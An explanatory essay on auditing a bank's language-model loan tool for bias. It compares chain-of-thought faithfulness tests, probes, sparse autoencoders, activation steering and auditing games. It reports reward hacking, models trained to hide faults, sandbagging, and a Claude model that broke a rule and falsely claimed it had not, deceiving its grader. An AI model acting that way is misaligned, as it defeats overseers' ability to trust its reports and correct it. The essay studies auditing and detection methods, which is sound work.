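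In Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favoured it. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.

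Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases with an acknowledgement of the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did, so a bank can infer little about one model from a good result for another.

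Faithfulness rates also depend on how cases are classified. Three classification methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so a faithfulness score means little unless the auditor also reports the method used.

For the loan tool, the most useful result may be the difference between the models' intermediate reasoning and their final answers. In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the intermediate reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) interprets this gap as a sign of large-scale divergence between the two. A keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, so the real gap may be smaller. But the loan officer reads the final answer, and a bank that stores only that answer could lose the better evidence.

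A tool's written reasoning can provide evidence of bias but can't rule it out. If the text cites an applicant's birthplace as a risk, an auditor has grounds to question the bank. If the text never mentions origin, origin may still have affected the decision. Claude, for example, changed its decision on 63 résumés without mentioning race or gender. The hint test has a similar limit, because it only catches omissions of factors that the tester planted. Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves auditors less to examine.

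### Reading a concept from activations

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. A probe is a small formula that tries to read one concept from that list:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. To build a probe for origin, an auditor runs a few thousand loan files through the model and labels the applicants who were born abroad. The training software then finds weights that give those applicants high scores. The auditor tests the probe on files that weren't used in training.

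A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading here. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test applicants were born abroad. The probe correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its flags are wrong. It still classifies 900 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, and this 90 percent accuracy is the same as that of a useless probe that labelled everyone "born here". The auditor has to report both error rates, which are 10 percent of foreign-born applicants missed and 10 percent of the others wrongly flagged.

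Even a very accurate probe for origin may have learned something else. Recent immigrants tend to have short employment histories in the country, so a probe trained on their files could be detecting short histories instead. Testing it on immigrants with long local careers would help show which of the two it detects.

A probe also finds only what the auditor thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't require the auditor to decide this in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which favors text that includes whatever information the activation contains.

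Researchers used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team traced the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. This case should concern a lender because the model had attributed a first language to a user on almost no evidence.

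However, the method's descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, such as invented quotations. Themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that the descriptions repeat at several points in the text is more likely to be true. The method is therefore a good source of leads, but an auditor would take a considerable risk by reporting one of its statements as a finding.

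### Breaking a computation into parts

An activation usually mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + 2.1 × feature 88 + 0.7 × feature 4,031 + …

Training finds the dictionary and keeps almost all its entries at zero for any given text. A person or another model then labels each entry, for example as "missed payment", based on the passages that activate it. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

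An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, testers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". A bank's log would show that the credit agency had reported a missed payment, but an attribution graph could show that something else had influenced the model's decision more.

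However, failing to find a feature for an attribute is only weak evidence that the model does not represent it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) searched four layers of Google's Gemma-3-12B for features that responded to the race suggested by an applicant's name. They found none with a recognisable racial meaning, even though other tests showed that the model did represent this information. It may have been spread over many dictionary entries, or the dictionary may have been too small.

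Different analysts can also get different breakdowns of the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this would matter for a technical file under the AI Act. In the experiment, GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale searched for the circuit responsible using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the sort Annex IV might call for.

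Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour was located in the model's early layers (41.1 percent of analyses), followed by the late layers (28.5 percent). A competent analyst could have given a regulator either statement.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the problem, because much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1 percent, which is still too high for a company's formal account of its system. The numbers may not carry over to a large modern model, and Mahale doesn't claim that they do.

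### Changing the model and watching the output

The strongest internal evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher alters an activation and checks whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks used one in their hiring study. They computed a direction that separates the average activations of two groups, then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

new activation = v − (v·u − m) × u

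Here v is the original activation, u is the direction with its length set to 1, v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. For example, suppose v has only two components, with v = (5, 10) and u = (0.6, 0.8), so v·u = 3 + 8 = 11. If the groups average 9 and 5 along this direction, m is 7. The formula subtracts 4 × u and leaves (2.6, 6.8), whose position along u is 7. It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to u.

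In four open models, this reduced gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. The directions that Karvonen and Marks had computed from short invented texts worked on real résumés, even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's. Names and colleges therefore seem to feed at least partly into the same internal signal, and a postcode might well do the same.

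Interventions can also damage the model. This one lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for one model and 3.7 for another. A cruder version, which set the signal to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. If an altered model changes its recommendation, the auditor has to rule out that it has become worse at the job. An unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that origin had no effect, since the model may also represent origin in a second place that the intervention doesn't touch.

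### Did the applicant's origin influence the loan?

A probe might show that the loan tool's model represents whether an applicant was born abroad. This wouldn't show that the bank discriminated against the refused applicant. The model processes the whole file, including the place of birth, and may represent many facts that don't affect its recommendation.

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 percent of those with White-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.83). But inside the model,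 the average difference between the groups grew from close to zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

To test whether this difference could affect a decision, they took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and pushed the activations towards the other group. In layers 18 to 24, a push of 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushes in either direction hardly ever turned a refusal into an approval. In a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the push mostly affected applicants with Black-associated names instead. In a third, Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable changes.

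Tripathy and Buckmann's conclusion that auditing outputs isn't enough seems too strong for the decisions the model actually made. The average difference was only about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation, so the experiment's push of 40 times that difference was far larger than any real application would supply. The experiment shows that the model can react to the signal, but the 1,500 pairs are better evidence of whether it normally does, and they suggest that it doesn't.

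The two researchers also found that changing the instructions or training the model a little further could bring out the bias. The bank in this example has trained its model further on 20,000 old loan files, so finding no bias in the developer's original model would not show that the bank's version is unbiased.

To find out whether origin influenced real recommendations, the auditor should remove the signal at its natural strength. The paired test of the loan tool described earlier found 60 pairs with different outcomes, 42 against the foreign-origin version and 18 against the local one. The auditor could repeat it twice, with invented results like these:

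| Run | Only the foreign-origin version refused | Only the local-origin version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 42 | 18 |
| Origin signal moved to the midpoint | 14 | 13 |
| Unrelated signal altered by the same amount | 40 | 19 |

These figures would be good evidence that the gap depended on the signal the probe had found. The last row is a control. If it had also shown no gap, the auditor would have learned only that disturbing the model makes the gap disappear. If the middle row had stayed at 42 to 18, the auditor would have tested the wrong signal, but that wouldn't clear the bank, because the first row already shows that origin changes the outcome.

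Tripathy and Buckmann ran their own placebo test, using differences between names from the same racial group, and it changed far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so an auditor who uses this test should first scale the placebo to the size of the differences it is compared with.

For an individual applicant, the answer will often be less clear. Removing the signal might lower the probability of refusal from 71 to 66 percent. Origin would then have affected the probability, but the tool would probably have recommended refusal anyway. A court would have to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

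A report on such a test should give at least these error rates:

- how often the probe misses foreign-born applicants, and how often it wrongly flags others
- how often a placebo of the same size changes a recommendation
- how often the whole procedure finds a bias that someone has planted on purpose, and how often it "finds" one in a clean model
- how many recommendations on unrelated points, such as obvious arithmetic errors in a file, get worse after the intervention

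The rates for planted bias are the hardest to obtain, because they require models in which the right answer is known.

### Auditing games

Researchers train a fault into a model and then challenge others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams examined a model with a planted objective, and three identified the objective. Those three had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions.

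The model had learned to get higher scores by exploiting errors in the scoring system used in its training. Its builders had trained it on made-up documents about a fictitious research paper that listed 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate, but it was difficult to discover why the model added it.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to AI agents. Agents that could read the model's activations as text found the underlying cause without any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably managed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The result is impressive, but Anthropic's researchers built both the tool and the target. They also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, although they checked the new rules against reports they had graded by hand.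 The tool worked only at a suitable layer, and when they trained it on a later one, its descriptions no longer mentioned the scoring system.

A broader comparison is less favourable to internal methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is generous because no auditor could give a supervisor ten guesses.

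| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of targets, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models with the strongest training not to confess. Honesty steering did particularly badly because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

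One exception was a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent spotted this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with one of the outside tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had the right clue but failed to draw the conclusion. A more capable agent, or an experienced human, might learn more from the same tools.

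The planted faults most similar to the loan tool's are in medical models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to give Asian patients lower doses, young patients more aggressive treatment, and women more diagnoses of rheumatoid arthritis. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models and found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the results for age worse. Without internal tools, the auditor did better when a model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias, so that text is worth reading.

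Results also depended on how the researchers made the test models. Crude training can damage a model beyond planting the intended fault, which affects how much a tool reveals. A tool that finds 80 percent of planted biases may therefore find a larger or smaller share of the biases in a bank's real system. Planted faults could well be easier to find than natural ones, because a short burst of training tends to leave clear traces.

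### Internal analysis before a release

At least one large developer already uses these methods before it releases a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, has a section analyzing the model's internals. It covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and the internal signals behind destructive actions.

In one training episode, the model had to complete a task without using a macro (a shortcut in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its visible text contained no reasoning about this, but that the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, reports that such signs of concealment appeared regularly when the model broke rules. Another summary,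 *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before its own staff could use the model in agentic tools, and interpretability researchers took part. Interpretability analyses were part of the evidence for a deployment decision, alongside a much larger set of behavioural tests. The card for the next generation, copied on the page *claude fable 5*, again cites interpretability analyses in its summary of the model's alignment.

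This is an internal audit, since the company that examined the model also decided what to do with it. The findings are still more informative than a bare assurance, and some are unflattering. But they concern sabotage and deception, so they would not help a bank judge whether the model treats immigrants fairly.

The published error rates also rest on little data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, their method flagged 2. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the flags were understandable. The researchers took the resulting 4 percent as a rough noise level. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a reading of 8 percent on another test might be only noise.

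### Should regulators wait for these methods?

*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims that governance now demands, and calls for outside evaluators to get the access that internal methods require. It also cites work describing audits with these methods as increasingly practical for detecting hidden objectives and overt sabotage. The need for internal access is clearest when a model hides a fault from every test. In another 2025 auditing game, teams that could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

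Others expect records, behavioural tests and simpler models to be more useful to regulators. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says a full mechanistic account of how an agent behaves over a long task is far beyond current methods, but that researchers could soon understand particular mechanisms, such as the one that makes a model follow a harmful instruction. So the two camps disagree more about what a regulator should ask for now than about the science.

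Behavioural tests also have gaps, but researchers can fix some of them with little effort. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with mortgage applications stated the applicant's race outright, whereas real bias more often works through a proxy. Their study tested one such proxy, the neighbourhood, and needed no access to the models' internals.

How useful interpretability methods are to an auditor probably depends on the claim being checked. A large paired test can directly check a claim about outputs, such as "Foreign-born applicants get the same recommendations as others with the same finances." Internal analysis could at best explain the result. But no number of ordinary tests can establish that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its evaluators, because testers may never manage to create the situations in which it would do so. Internal methods can't establish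 this yet either, but they have a better chance of finding a warning sign.

The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on loans. A bank that lets a simple formula make the decision needs neither a probe nor an attribution graph. A bank that keeps the language model will learn more from testing another thousand paired files than from mapping the model's circuits. Internal evidence becomes worth the effort when a paired test has found a gap and nobody can work out where it comes from.

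### What would make a method admissible

No EU or Chinese authority has published an admissibility test for interpretability evidence, but researchers have proposed parts of one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that regulators distinguish software-generated hypotheses from findings that have passed a human or causal check. Human experts would review a random sample of the automatic explanations, perhaps 5 percent, and auditors would try to fool the software. By that standard, most autoencoder results and text descriptions are hypotheses.

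Mahale proposes a numerical test of whether analysts agree. A company would list every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report the share that leads to the most common conclusion. It could file that conclusion only if

share in agreement ≥ 1 − tolerance

Suppose that 85 of 100 defensible analyses conclude that origin influenced the loan tool. Since 15 percent disagree, the conclusion passes at a tolerance of 20 percent and fails at 10. In the GPT-2 experiment, 41 percent disagreed, so the conclusion failed at both. The test is useful to a regulator because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But a company could leave out settings that give inconvenient results, and the analyses could all be wrong even if they agree.

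*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* suggests grading claims from A to E according to how well they are supported. It also describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides the evidence it should. This tool would filter out careless reports, but it can't verify whether the evidence is true.

An audit therefore needs a test against known answers as well as agreement and good paperwork. For the loan tool, an independent laboratory could make 80 copies, plant a bias against foreign-born applicants in half of them, and ask the auditor to identify the biased copies. The planted bias should be about as weak as the one the auditor claims to detect, and the copies should otherwise work as well as the original, for the reasons Wang and colleagues give. Even if the auditor raised no false alarms among the 40 clean copies, the true false-alarm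 rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

The result would apply only to the version tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends repeating earlier analyses whenever the model gets further training or the analysis software improves. For a bank whose developer replaces the model every few months, these repeats could easily cost more than the original audit. A direction that separated applicants by origin in the old model may have no meaning in the new one, so the auditor would have to find the new model's equivalent before testing anything.
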